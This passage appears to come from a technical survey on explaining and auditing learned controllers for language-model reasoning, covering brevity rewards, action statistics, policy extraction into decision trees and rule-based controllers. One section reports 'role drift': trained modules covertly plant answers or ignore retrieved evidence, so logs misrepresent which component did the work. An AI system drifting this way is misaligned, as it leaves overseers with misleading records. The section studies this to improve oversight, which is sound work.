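*L* is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote on this attempt, and the longest and shortest lengths come from the correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they would earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1.0. A short wrong answer never earns more than a long right one. The shortest correct attempt earns 1.5 and the longest earns 1.0 even when the difference in length is small, such as when the only correct attempts took 1,000 and 1,020 tokens.

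Wen and colleagues also trained controllers with four other sets of values. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward for each attempt, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. The ratio of the brevity bonus to the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers should therefore matter most. Sorted by that ratio, their results follow a clear pattern. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which the reasoner scored 85.2% without a controller.

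| Right / wrong / largest bonus | Bonus ÷ gap | Accuracy | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 / −1.0 / 0.5 | 0.17 | 90.8% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 / −1.0 / 0.5 | 0.20 | 88.8% | 39.1% |
| 1.0 / −1.0 / 0.5 (default) | 0.25 | 88.0% | 42.5% |
| 1.0 / −0.5 / 0.5 | 0.33 | 85.8% | 45.6% |
| 1.0 / −1.0 / 1.0 | 0.50 | 82.0% | 55.1% |

The reduction in length follows the same order on the other four collections in Wen and colleagues' test. Accuracy varies less regularly. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the default setting scored 56.7% and the others between 30.7% and 44.0%. Only the default setting was more accurate than the uncontrolled reasoner on all five collections. Still, we can tell a good deal from the formula alone about how strongly each controller will shorten the reasoning.

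### Why averages don't explain a single choice

On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, MetaCtrl chose Continue 65.8% of the time, compared with 77.2% on the hardest. Its use of Stop Think fell from 15.0% to 5.0%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the controller intervenes more cautiously on harder problems.

These are shares of decisions, and a harder problem usually involves more decisions because the reasoner writes more paragraphs. Stop Think can occur only once per problem because it ends the reasoning. Suppose a controller always stops the reasoner, at its 7th decision on easy problems and its 20th on hard ones. Stop Think would then make up 14% of its decisions on easy problems and 5% on hard ones, close to what Wen and colleagues found, even though the controller used it once on every problem.

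The same problem affects Wen and colleagues' comparison between collections. The controller intervened (chose anything other than Continue) in 30.8% to 38.1% of decisions on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the reasoner. On AIME 2024 it intervened in only 13.2% to 20.9%, but each problem involved many more decisions. We would expect a lower rate over more decisions if the number of interventions per problem stayed roughly constant. Wen and colleagues instead take the difference as evidence that length alone doesn't explain how often the controller intervenes. Counting interventions per problem would help to separate the two explanations.

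The change during training is too large to dismiss in this way. On the hardest problems, the untrained controller chose Continue 0.6% of the time and Fast Think 86.9% of the time. After training, the figures were 77.2% and 7.6%. The main thing it learned was to leave the reasoner alone. Over the course of training, accuracy on a validation set rose from about 79% to about 87%, and the average length of the reasoning rose from roughly 1,100 to 1,550 tokens. (Wen and colleagues also report that training shortened the output on harder problems by 40.4% to 49.4%. That is hard to square with the rise unless they are comparing it with the reasoner working alone.)

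Action counts can show that training changed a policy, and roughly how, but not why the controller chooses one action over another at a given moment. Wen and colleagues gave the same four actions to several much larger models. The reasoner scored 76.4% on MATH-500 with GPT-5.6-Luna as controller and 82.0% with GLM-5.2. Both models often shortened the reasoning on difficult problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used the actions in proportions closest to MetaCtrl's, but the reasoner scored only 84.6% under its control, slightly worse than with no controller and 3.4 points worse than with MetaCtrl. The results probably differ because the two controllers gave their commands at different points in the reasoning, which the averages leave out.

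Two logged examples show how little we can infer from how often a controller chooses an action. In the first, the reasoner had to simplify an expression with complex numbers. Working alone, it wrote 7,043 tokens, many of them rechecking an answer it already had. Under MetaCtrl it wrote 957. The controller chose Stop Think just after the reasoner had written that the expression equals −1, which suggests the rule "stop once an answer appears". The second problem asked how many handshakes take place between six witches and ten sorcerers if nobody shakes hands within their own group. The controller chose Stop Think after the reasoner had described the problem but before it had written any answer, so the rule fails. Stop Think's 15% share of decisions on easy problems could not have shown this, because that share is compatible with the rule.

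An investigator could edit the text, as with the padded Rembrandt question, and see whether the action changes. For example, they could delete the sentence containing −1. Because the controller picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, the investigator would need to compare those probabilities before and after the edit, or sample the action many times.

### A component may not do the job in its name

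So far, the names have at least described the instruction that the reasoner received. But training can also change what a component does while its name stays the same. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026; not the Cao who worked on ProbTree) call this *role drift* in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* They studied systems that run components in a fixed order, without a controller to choose between actions, but a controller's "decompose" or "retrieve" action usually hands the work to a component of this kind.

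Their first system answers multi-hop questions. A 7-billion-parameter decomposer receives the question and some supporting passages, and splits the question into simpler ones, which a much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter solver answers in order. As in ProbTree, the decomposer is supposed to write placeholders ("Where did #1 die?") and leave the solver to find the painter's name. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer.

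Over ten rounds of training, accuracy rose from 24% to 55%, and the share of sub-questions that contained an answer the solver was supposed to find rose from 14% to 60%. That share tripled in a single round after the fourth. In one example, the decomposer had to ask about the county where Imperial, Texas is located. It read the name in the passages and wrote "Pecos County" into the later sub-questions. A log of this system would show a decomposition followed by several solving steps both before and after the change. Although the log would correctly record which component ran, it would mislead readers about which one found the answers.

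To measure how much of the improvement depended on this, Cao and colleagues trained the system again with a penalty for leaving the assigned role. For each possible next token *v*, they calculated how much the role instructions changed its probability compared with neutral instructions:

*u*(*v*) = log *p*(*v* | role instructions) − log *p*(*v* | neutral instructions)

The penalty subtracts from each of these differences their average over the most likely tokens, then grows as the centered differences move away from their values before reinforcement learning. The decomposer can still improve, but the role instructions should keep influencing it in the same way. With the penalty, the share of sub-questions with planted answers stayed at about 14%, and accuracy reached only 29.7%. On average, 86% of the original gain disappeared.

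That number is only a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from planting answers. It varied by 19 points across three training runs, and the test set had 200 questions. The penalty also seems to interfere with other learning. When Cao and colleagues tried different strengths, medium penalties gave lower accuracy than the strongest one, even though the strongest was best at preventing planted answers. A more direct test would replace every planted name in the drifted decomposer's sub-questions with its placeholder and run the solver again.

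Cao and colleagues' second system retrieves passages and gives them to a reader, which must use them to answer yes or no. The researchers tested the reader by changing the evidence. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The real passages place both in California, and the altered ones move Mount Diablo to Nevada, so a reader that relies on the passages should switch from yes to no. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the reader's answers matched the altered evidence. By the end of training, this had fallen to 54% according to the paper's text, or 59% according to its results table. A reader that ignored the passages would score about 51%.

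The reader had learned to rely more on its memory, probably because the retriever sometimes fetched the wrong passage. When Cao and colleagues gave it unrelated passages, it still answered 18.7% of questions correctly, compared with 3.0% for a reader trained with the penalty. Many of its answers therefore didn't come from the documents, though a person looking at the log would see a retrieval before every answer and might well conclude that they did.

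### When the actions have no names

Some controllers learn their own actions instead of choosing from a list written by people, and these actions are sets of numbers without labels. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), the actions are changes to a model's internal activations. That model learned to predict the movements of agents rather than text. The agents, which either move on a grid or are simulated four-legged robots, visit coloured locations in a set order.

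The controller produces a code, *z*, and a small network turns the code into a matrix *U* that alters the activations *e* halfway through the model:

*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

A switch, β, between 0 and 1 determines how long each code lasts:

*z*(now) = β × *z*(new) + (1 − β) × *z*(previous)

A β near 0 keeps the old code, and a β near 1 replaces it with a new one. One action can therefore guide the model through a long series of movements. No training labels specified what the codes should stand for or when to switch.

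Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the model represented anything that a controller's actions could use. They found that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations, could identify the location an agent was heading for. They then used the correct labels to train a separate matrix for each destination. When they switched these matrices on in the right order, the model completed routes that were longer than any in training and had the destinations in new orders. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

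For the controller that learned without labels, the switch coincided almost perfectly with the true moments when an agent finished one part of its route and started another. The paper also reports that individual codes corresponded to actions such as "go to blue" and kept their meaning when the layout changed. The result depended on freezing the model first. When the model and the controller were trained together, the controller usually switched only once, at the beginning, and its actions no longer lined up with the parts of the route.

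All of these checks needed a list of the true destinations, which Kobayashi and colleagues had because they designed the tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest language model reasoning for future work, but nobody has such a list for the steps of an open-ended argument, so an investigator would have to propose a meaning for each code before testing it.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) applied unnamed actions to language in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action*. Their system, CoLA, chooses one of a fixed set of learned codes before every token. During training, one network looks at the text so far and the actual next token, and assigns a code to that step. A version of Llama-3.1-8B learns to predict the token from the earlier text and the code. Another network, the policy, learns to choose the code without seeing the next token. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the policy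 without changing the other networks. When CoLA generates text, the language model always picks the most likely token given the earlier text and the code, so any randomness in the text comes from the choice of codes.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the codes affect the meaning of the text. They had the system continue the same openings several times with randomly chosen codes, and used a separate model to measure how similar the continuations were. Random codes produced more varied continuations than ordinary sampling from Llama. After reinforcement learning, CoLA scored 42.4 on MATH-500, compared with 38.2 for a Llama model without the codes. These tests show that the codes affect what the model writes and that a policy can learn to use them, but they don't establish what any particular code means.

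Counts of how often CoLA's policy uses each code would be easy to collect but would mean very little. An investigator could study what a code does by swapping it for another while keeping the earlier text fixed, and seeing which tokens become more likely across many different texts. This might produce a description such as "makes a number more likely", which the investigator could then test on further texts. But CoLA chooses a code for every token, so even with a correct description of each code, the log of a single long answer could have thousands of entries.

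## Can a learned policy be translated into rules that people can follow?

Researchers can fit a surrogate policy, such as a small decision tree, to a controller's actions and read the rule from the surrogate. If they only count the actions, people have to guess the rule behind them. The surrogate doesn't always match the controller, so people who read it need to know where the two differ.

### Learning from the imitator's own mistakes

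The obvious method is to run the learned policy on many questions, record each state and the action chosen, and fit a decision tree to the records. If the policy never makes more than three calls to the reasoner, for example, the records contain no state with four calls. A tree that makes a fourth call instead of stopping then reaches a state unlike any of its examples, where another mistake is more likely.

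Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if an imitator errs with probability ε in the states the original policy visits, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average when it acts alone for *T* steps. With an error rate of 1% and runs of 20 steps, that is an average of up to 4 mistakes per run, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

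Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), also collects examples from the states that the imitator reaches:

1. Run the original policy and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to the records.
3. Let the surrogate choose the actions, and record the states it reaches.
4. Give each of those states to the original policy and record the action it would have taken.
5. Add these examples to the earlier ones, fit a new surrogate and return to step 3.
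6. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that performs best in validation.

Under the proof's conditions, the best surrogate's mistakes grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². The procedure needs access to the original policy, so a log isn't enough. With a language model, step 3 also means running the reasoner again, because the surrogate's choices lead to text that hasn't been generated yet.

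### How 94% fidelity can hide the decision that matters

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) criticises this with the example of learning to drive near a cliff edge, where some errors are much worse than others.

The same problem can arise with a reasoning controller. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions and stops early in 50 of them. A surrogate tree matches 940 of the 1,000 decisions, but anyone using it to predict early stops would miss 40 of the 50. Its fidelity is 94% overall and about 98% on the other 950 decisions, but only 20% on early stops. A tree that never stopped early but matched every other decision would score higher overall, at 95%. Reporting fidelity separately for each action would reveal the problem.

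Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. It takes the weights from the original policy's Q-values:

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*V*(*s*) is the expected total reward if the original policy chooses the action, and the second term is the expected total for the worst available action. VIPER follows the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples the training examples in proportion to their weights. If the weight in the invented example were 0.5 at each early stop and 0.02 elsewhere, early stops would rise from 5% to about 57% of the training examples.

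The weights help only if the reward reflects what the reader wants to know. If the designers put no penalty on calls, continuing too long might lose no reward. VIPER would then give early stops almost no weight, even if an operator mainly wanted to understand them.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that ranking surrogates by how often they agree with the original policy can put the worse performer first. In their example, the original policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect the largest reward. A surrogate that always goes left matches it everywhere except at the turn, and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees with it almost everywhere, but reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large. The second surrogate is the better replacement for the original policy but a very poor explanation of it, so measuring a surrogate's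 reward can't replace measuring its fidelity.

### Trees that software can check but people can't follow

VIPER's best-known test was the video game Pong. The original policy was a deep Q-network that took the screen's pixels as input, while the tree used named quantities such as the ball's position and velocity. A tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Tree size also depended on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, while the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below the original network.

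*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always trace the path that led to an action in a decision tree, but can't do a deep tree's computations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so they may be larger than necessary.

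Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify, and one of their checks is a warning to anyone who reads a surrogate as an explanation. A 31-node tree played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in testing. A program that searches for violations of a rule then found a starting position, near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. Someone reading the tree to understand the network would have blamed the network for a mistake that only the tree made. (Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and the program then proved that it never loses.)

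### Flowcharts for deciding what to look at next

The closest precedent for explaining a reasoning controller comes from research on human planning. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) uses a game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths. Each of the tree's 12 positions hides a gain or a loss, and before moving, the player can reveal any of them for one game dollar each. A policy for this game decides which position to reveal next and when to stop. A controller that chooses between retrieving again and answering makes much the same kind of decision, which is a form of metareasoning.

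In the game's three main versions, gains and losses were largest at the last step of the climb, largest at the first step, or equally large at every step. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the best policy for each version by dynamic programming, an exact method, rather than by reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, needs only examples of a policy's choices and a way to simulate the task, so it could also be applied to policies found by reinforcement learning.

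AI-Interpret starts from recorded runs of the policy (64 for each version) and a list of 14,206 true-or-false statements about the game. An example is "this position is on the highest level among those not yet revealed". The researchers wrote 41 basic statements, and a grammar combined them into the full list. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Convert every recorded choice into a list of trues and falses.
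2. Group choices with similar lists, and score each group by its size and by how well a formula can describe it.
3. Search for formulas that accept the policy's choices and reject worse ones. A formula can join up to five statements with "and", and several such combinations with "or".
4. Play 100,000 simulated games with each candidate formula. Among those that score about as well as the best, keep the one that uses the fewest statements.
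5. Accept that formula if it earns at least 70% of the original policy's score. Otherwise, discard the group of choices with the lowest score and search again.

Step 5 lets the algorithm leave out behaviour that it can't describe simply. Across a set of benchmark tests, the final formulas were based on an average of 59% of the recorded choices. They are therefore simple strategies that earn nearly as much reward as the original policy, but they may describe little of what it does in the remaining cases.

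When the largest values were at the last step, the rule was to reveal top-level positions until a 48 (the highest possible value) appears, and then stop. This earned 39.17 points per game, compared with 39.97 for the best policy. When the largest values were at the first step, the rule was to reveal all the first-level positions and then move, which earned 28.47 points, compared with 30.14 for the best policy. The version with equal values needed a more complicated rule, which earned only 7.03 points, compared with 9.33 for the best policy. Skirzyński and colleagues turned the formulas into flowchart questions by hand and revised the wording after trying it out on people, so the last part of the translation wasn't automatic.

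### How well did people follow the flowcharts?

In three experiments, people recruited online played ten rounds with or without a flowchart. The table gives medians. "Agreement" is the share of a person's clicks that matched the flowchart, with a deduction for too few clicks.

| Largest values | People analysed | Agreement without → with flowchart | Score without → with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
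| Last step | 157 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 33.25 → 36.80 |
| First step | 146 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.85 → 24.45 |
| Equal at every step | 119 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.00 → 6.20 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in score in the second experiment (*p* = 0.14), where people's natural habit of checking the next step first already works well. The reported test statistics imply that if we picked one person from each group at random, the person with the flowchart would have the higher agreement about 71%, 77% and 82% of the time in the three experiments, and the higher score about 66%, 55% and 69% of the time.

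The agreement figures probably overstate the flowcharts' benefit, because people who had a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. The scores are more convincing, because the flowchart groups scored as well as the others or better without being paid for their scores.

People still found the rules surprisingly hard to follow. Even with the flowchart available and money at stake, only 48% of people in the first experiment reached more than 80% agreement with it. In the third, only 25% did, even though they had practised answering the flowchart's questions. These flowcharts asked only a few questions each, so people are very unlikely to be able to follow a tree with hundreds of nodes.

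A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared the flowcharts with ordinary feedback. After each round, the feedback group learned whether their first move had been right and, if not, which move would have been better. The flowchart group had higher median agreement (49.8% versus 34.9%) and a higher median score (20.10 versus 14.25). Flowcharts again made no significant difference when the largest values were at the first step.

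Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether the grouping in step 2 was necessary. AI-Interpret found an acceptable rule in all 120 benchmark runs. A version that discarded recorded runs at random succeeded in 40, and the older method that AI-Interpret builds on, which discards nothing, succeeded in 26. Average scores were 87.3%, 31.1% and 19.5% of the best possible, counting each failure as zero. When the other two methods found a rule, it averaged roughly 90% of the best possible score. About two thirds of these successes came in the version of the game with the largest values at the last step. Grouping therefore seems to matter mainly for finding a simple rule at all.

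Skirzyński and colleagues planned to turn the trees into programs that specify the next operation, and they expected people to find these programs much easier than flowcharts. They also reported that their group's new methods could compute policies for planning problems with thousands of positions, while standard methods could handle only 20 to 30.

The experiments show that people can use a rule extracted from a policy. This is a demanding test of the rule's clarity, but it doesn't test how closely the rule matches the policy, because none of the experiments asked people to predict what the original policy would do.

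### Shorter rules for harder tasks

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from deep reinforcement learning policies whose actions are quantities, such as how hard to turn a joint. An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many small steps to follow a slanted boundary. ORCAID instead tests weighted sums of variables and gives a linear formula for the action in each region. It then merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both well enough, and improves the rules with rounds of DAgger.

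Because the actions are quantities, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the original's. Their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, are a real case of fidelity failing to predict performance. (Size counts the conditions and coefficients in the rules.)

| Surrogate | Error (thousandths) | Share of original's reward | Size |
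|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 51 | 89% | 720 |
| Cubist (an older rule learner) | 46 | 86% | 850 |
| Decision tree | 56 | 17% | 4,238 |
| RuleFit (rules added into one formula) | 77 | 85% | 287 |

The decision tree's error was only slightly higher than ORCAID's, but it lost most of the reward. RuleFit had by far the largest error, yet it kept 85% of the reward. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such mismatches between error and reward to small deviations that build up over time and lead the surrogate to different states than the original policy would reach.

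On nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules kept between 78% and 103% of the original policy's reward. Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID on seven of the tasks and tied on another, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that ORCAID represents the original policy more accurately than competing methods. ORCAID's advantage is that its models were smaller than Cubist's on all nine tasks. For a swinging pendulum, ORCAID's model had a size of 59, compared with 250 for Cubist's.

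A small model isn't always easy to understand. One of ORCAID's conditions for the pendulum is −0.24*y* − 0.97 × (angular velocity) ≤ −0.60. People can check this with a calculator, but most would struggle to say what it means. For the running robot, which VIPER also had difficulty with, ORCAID's rules had a size of 3,215.

The rules helped find faults in the original policies. A simulated swimmer should behave the same way when its posture is mirrored. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored the condition of an extracted rule and made the swimmer follow the mirrored rule instead of the original policy. Some of these changes raised the reward by a few percent, which suggests that the original policy hadn't fully learned the symmetry. This is better evidence than a fidelity score because it comes from intervening on the original policy's behaviour.

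### Judging clarity with language models

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models as judges and left a survey of people for future work. Each judge read a description of the task and two surrogates, scored both on 15 questions, and chose a winner. All six preferred ORCAID to the decision tree on seven of the nine tasks, and they split evenly on the other two. Against Cubist, ORCAID won unanimously on eight tasks and tied on one.

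The judges never saw the original policy, so they could judge how tidy the two sets of rules looked but not whether either set described the policy correctly. Some questions still asked about this, such as whether the explanation revealed biases in the original policy's decisions. Several others asked about the number of regions or parameters, so the scores partly repeat the size comparison. ORCAID was also "Model A" in every comparison, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report swapping the order.

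Prediction would be a more direct test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in model with explanations and another without them, and measures how much better the first predicts the outputs of the model being explained. A surrogate policy could be tested in the same way, by giving the stand-in the extracted rules and some new states and counting how often it names the original controller's action. Rules that are clear but wrong would score badly.

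### Can people predict the next action?

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) shows how to test whether people can predict what an agent will do. Participants watched clips of an agent playing a game and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched a new ten-second clip and chose the agent's next action from a short list that included "I don't know". Including that option helps distinguish people who misunderstand the policy from those who have no idea how it works.

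*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested how well people could predict an agent's actions from several forms of explanation. They predicted significantly better with a decision tree than with either of two text versions, but they preferred to use the text. However, people with little experience of computer science did better with one of the text versions than with the tree or a program. Controllers for language models will have many users without a technical background, so testing a decision tree only on engineers could give a misleading result.

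Rules drawn from a learned policy can change what people do. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a study in which participants worked with a simulated robot that advised them whether to put on protective gear at each of 45 locations. The robot produced its explanations from a decision tree of its learned policy. Some participants saw the path through the tree that led to the advice, and others also saw how the tree had changed after the latest result. The second group made significantly more correct decisions than people who saw only the path or no explanation. They also followed the robot's advice more often, especially when it told them not to wear the gear. If the robot had been less reliable, being more willing to follow its advice could have done harm.

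### When the state is a page of text

VIPER, AI-Interpret and ORCAID all fitted rules to states that people could describe with named variables or statements. The original policy doesn't have to use the same description, as VIPER's Pong network shows. An investigator could therefore keep a text-reading controller unchanged and fit a tree that uses statements about each state, such as "the question names two people" or "the last two documents disagree".

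Somebody would have to think of the right statements. A game with 12 positions needed 41 basic statements and thousands of combinations, and nobody has a comparable list for everything that might matter in a paragraph of English. If the controller responds to something that isn't on the list, the tree will use listed statements that tend to accompany it, just as question length could substitute for the reasoner's confidence in the earlier example.

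Deciding whether a statement is true can also be difficult. MetaCtrl seemed to end the reasoning when "The reasoner has already written an answer" was true, but on the handshake problem it stopped the reasoner before any answer had appeared. Checking this statement across thousands of states would probably take another language model, whose errors would end up in the tree. AI-Interpret might also discard cases like the handshake problem as too awkward to describe, leaving a simple rule that omits the exception.

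Covering nearby states is also harder when the state is text. ORCAID adds a little random noise to its variables and records what the original policy does. Text has no equivalent to this noise, because even a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", may reverse the meaning. Paraphrases are the nearest substitute, but someone has to check that they preserve the meaning.

Testing candidate rules could also take a lot of computation. AI-Interpret ran 100,000 games to test each formula. With four calls to the reasoner per question, a test on 100,000 questions would take 400,000 calls per formula. An investigator could use far fewer questions, but the shortage of data would be worst for rare actions. If a controller stops early in 5% of its decisions, 1,000 decisions provide only 50 examples to learn from and test on.

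Bahloul and Malberg's controller would be a sensible place to start, because its state contains named features as well as a sentence embedding. An investigator could fit a decision tree to the named features alone and a more flexible surrogate to all the inputs, then compare how closely each one matches the controller on each action. If the tree did nearly as well, it would be a readable candidate for the controller's rule, and the investigator could test it by changing the features one at a time. If it did much worse, the controller would probably be using information in the embedding that the named features miss, and simplifying the tree wouldn't reveal what that information was.

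## Can a controller be built readable from the start, and at what cost?

Designers can let a readable rule make the decisions instead of fitting a surrogate to an opaque controller. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the general case for this. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model; otherwise the explanation is wrong somewhere, and its readers may not know where. Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features.

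That condition is a problem for controllers that read text. Still, a more readable design doesn't have to perform worse. Bahloul and Malberg's greedy solver, which tried strategies in a fixed order, beat most of their learned controllers.

### Solving the decisions in advance

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, studied jobs such as phone support, where people can list every action an agent might need. They put a controller around an ordinary language model. The controller sends the next message or tool call itself when it can, and calls the model only when it can't. They call the combination a *Bellman language model*, after Richard Bellman's equation for the best action in each state. They built the controller in three steps:

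1. Simple rules, such as patterns that match certain words, turn each logged conversation into a series of states. A state contains only a few facts: the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check to make.
2. A program counts how often each outcome occurs and measures the cost of each action, here in customer turns.
3. A standard algorithm finds the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

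In a simplified example, a customer can't send picture messages. The phone can have any combination of three faults, and each check finds and fixes one of them. The probabilities come from eight past cases.

| Fault | Past cases with it | Probability | Turns to check | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming off while abroad | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode on | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
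| Phone set to 2G only | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |

The policy makes the checks in order of the last column, and a conversation ends when the last fault is gone. The four customers with the 2G fault need all three checks, which take 4 turns per customer. Three customers have only the roaming fault and need 1 turn each, and the remaining customer needs 2. This order takes 21 turns in total, and the other five possible orders take between 22 and 30.

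A troubleshooting guide divides the full version's 14 checks into three stages. Roaming has the highest probability per turn (0.61) but comes third, because the guide puts two other checks in an earlier stage. Anyone can read this reason from a table, and it is the actual cause of the order. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did the same job alone, it asked about travel only after seven other checks, and no such table explains why.

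In this case, readability didn't reduce accuracy. On 114 test cases from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 without the controller and 109 with it. The average number of model calls per conversation fell from 20.9 to 1.5. Opus solved 110 without the controller and 112 with it, and the average fell from 16.9 calls to 0.25.

The calculated order contributed little to these gains. In a test of an earlier version, Qwen solved 102 of 114 cases with the calculated order, 103 with the guide's own order and 97 with a random order. On its own, Qwen failed mostly by handing customers to a human before trying every check, whereas the controller keeps working through the list. The table therefore explains why the roaming question came third, but the controller succeeded mainly because it made every relevant check.

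Vatsa and Eiers also wrote the checklist into Qwen's prompt and left every decision to the model. Qwen then solved 69 cases, compared with 31 without the checklist. A readable rule in a prompt may influence a model's actions without determining them. In a separate coding task, the agent followed only 6.5% of a controller's suggestions to stop.

### When no state covers the situation

When a customer asks an unexpected question or gives an answer that the rules can't parse, the language model receives the whole conversation and writes the reply. The decision on that turn is as opaque as it would be without a controller. The controller takes over again on the next turn.

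New states were rare. The 1,721 training conversations produced 69 states, and none of the last 179 conversations added another. By a standard statistical rule, a run of 179 conversations with no new state gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% (3/179) of future conversations will contain one. In test conversations where a model worked alone, 2 of 965 reached a new state. Most of Qwen's remaining 1.5 calls per conversation therefore probably came from replies that the rules couldn't parse.

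A new fault doesn't necessarily create a new state, because the state records which check comes next, not which fault the phone has. The guide's check for that fault is still on the list, in last place. On 60 cases with faults missing from the training data, Qwen succeeded in 97.8% of attempts with the controller and 67.2% without it.

A state can also cover a situation badly by grouping conversations that need different actions. Write *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) for the lowest expected cost of finishing a conversation *s* after action *a*. Suppose that for any two conversations *s* and *s′* in the same state, and for every action,

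|*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*\*(*s′*, *a*)| ≤ ε

Vatsa and Eiers proved that the grouping then adds at most 2ε to the expected cost for each decision. If ε were 0.1 turns and a conversation had 15 decisions, the grouping would add at most 3 turns on average. The bound is useful only if someone can estimate ε.

The method helped less on other jobs. When a coding agent fixed faults in SymPy, a mathematics library, the state determined only 15% to 22% of its turns, because most of the work was writing code. The best controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, as did the simple rule "stop at the first passing test". The telecom evidence is much stronger, but it comes from one benchmark, and language models played the customers, who may vary less than real ones.

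### Rules that choose among opaque skills

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, put readable rules only at the top of a system. They worked on video games, including Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and surfaces for oxygen. They trained a separate neural network for each of these skills, with its own reward. At every step, a set of rules chooses which network controls the submarine:

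1. Surface if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers.
2. Otherwise, fight if an enemy is close.
3. Otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each rule applies only when the earlier ones don't, so exactly one rule accounts for each choice. GPT-4o drafted the rules from the game's manual, and Emunds and colleagues then changed the thresholds and the order.

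They compared the rules with a learned chooser, which picks the skill with the highest estimated total reward. In a mixed version, rules decide which skills are allowed and a learned chooser picks among them. The table gives averages over six training runs. In Kangaroo, the other game in the table, the goal is to climb to the top platform.

| Chooser | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo level completed |
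|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 70.6% |
| Rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 83.8% |
| Mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 85.6% |

The rules did no worse than the learned chooser in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, they scored 45% less but got further through the level. An agent can earn points there by boxing monkeys instead of climbing, so whether the rules did worse depends on whether we care about the points or the goal. The learned chooser's Kangaroo scores also varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1,771) that the difference in scores may be due to chance.

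Emunds and colleagues then removed the enemies from Seaquest without retraining. The submarine collected 41.0 divers on average with the rules and 6.7 with the learned chooser. With no enemy close, the second rule never applied, so the rules sent the submarine after divers whenever possible. Readable rules weren't always more robust, though. After a similar change to Kangaroo, the agent completed 52.0% of the level with the rules and 58.9% with the learned chooser.

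The mixed version is less readable than it looks. In Seaquest, its rules always allowed fighting. It chose to collect divers in about 20% of all steps, or 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, so the rules must have allowed collecting in about two thirds of steps. In all of those, the learned chooser had at least two options, so the rules alone would explain the choice of skill in at most a third of steps.

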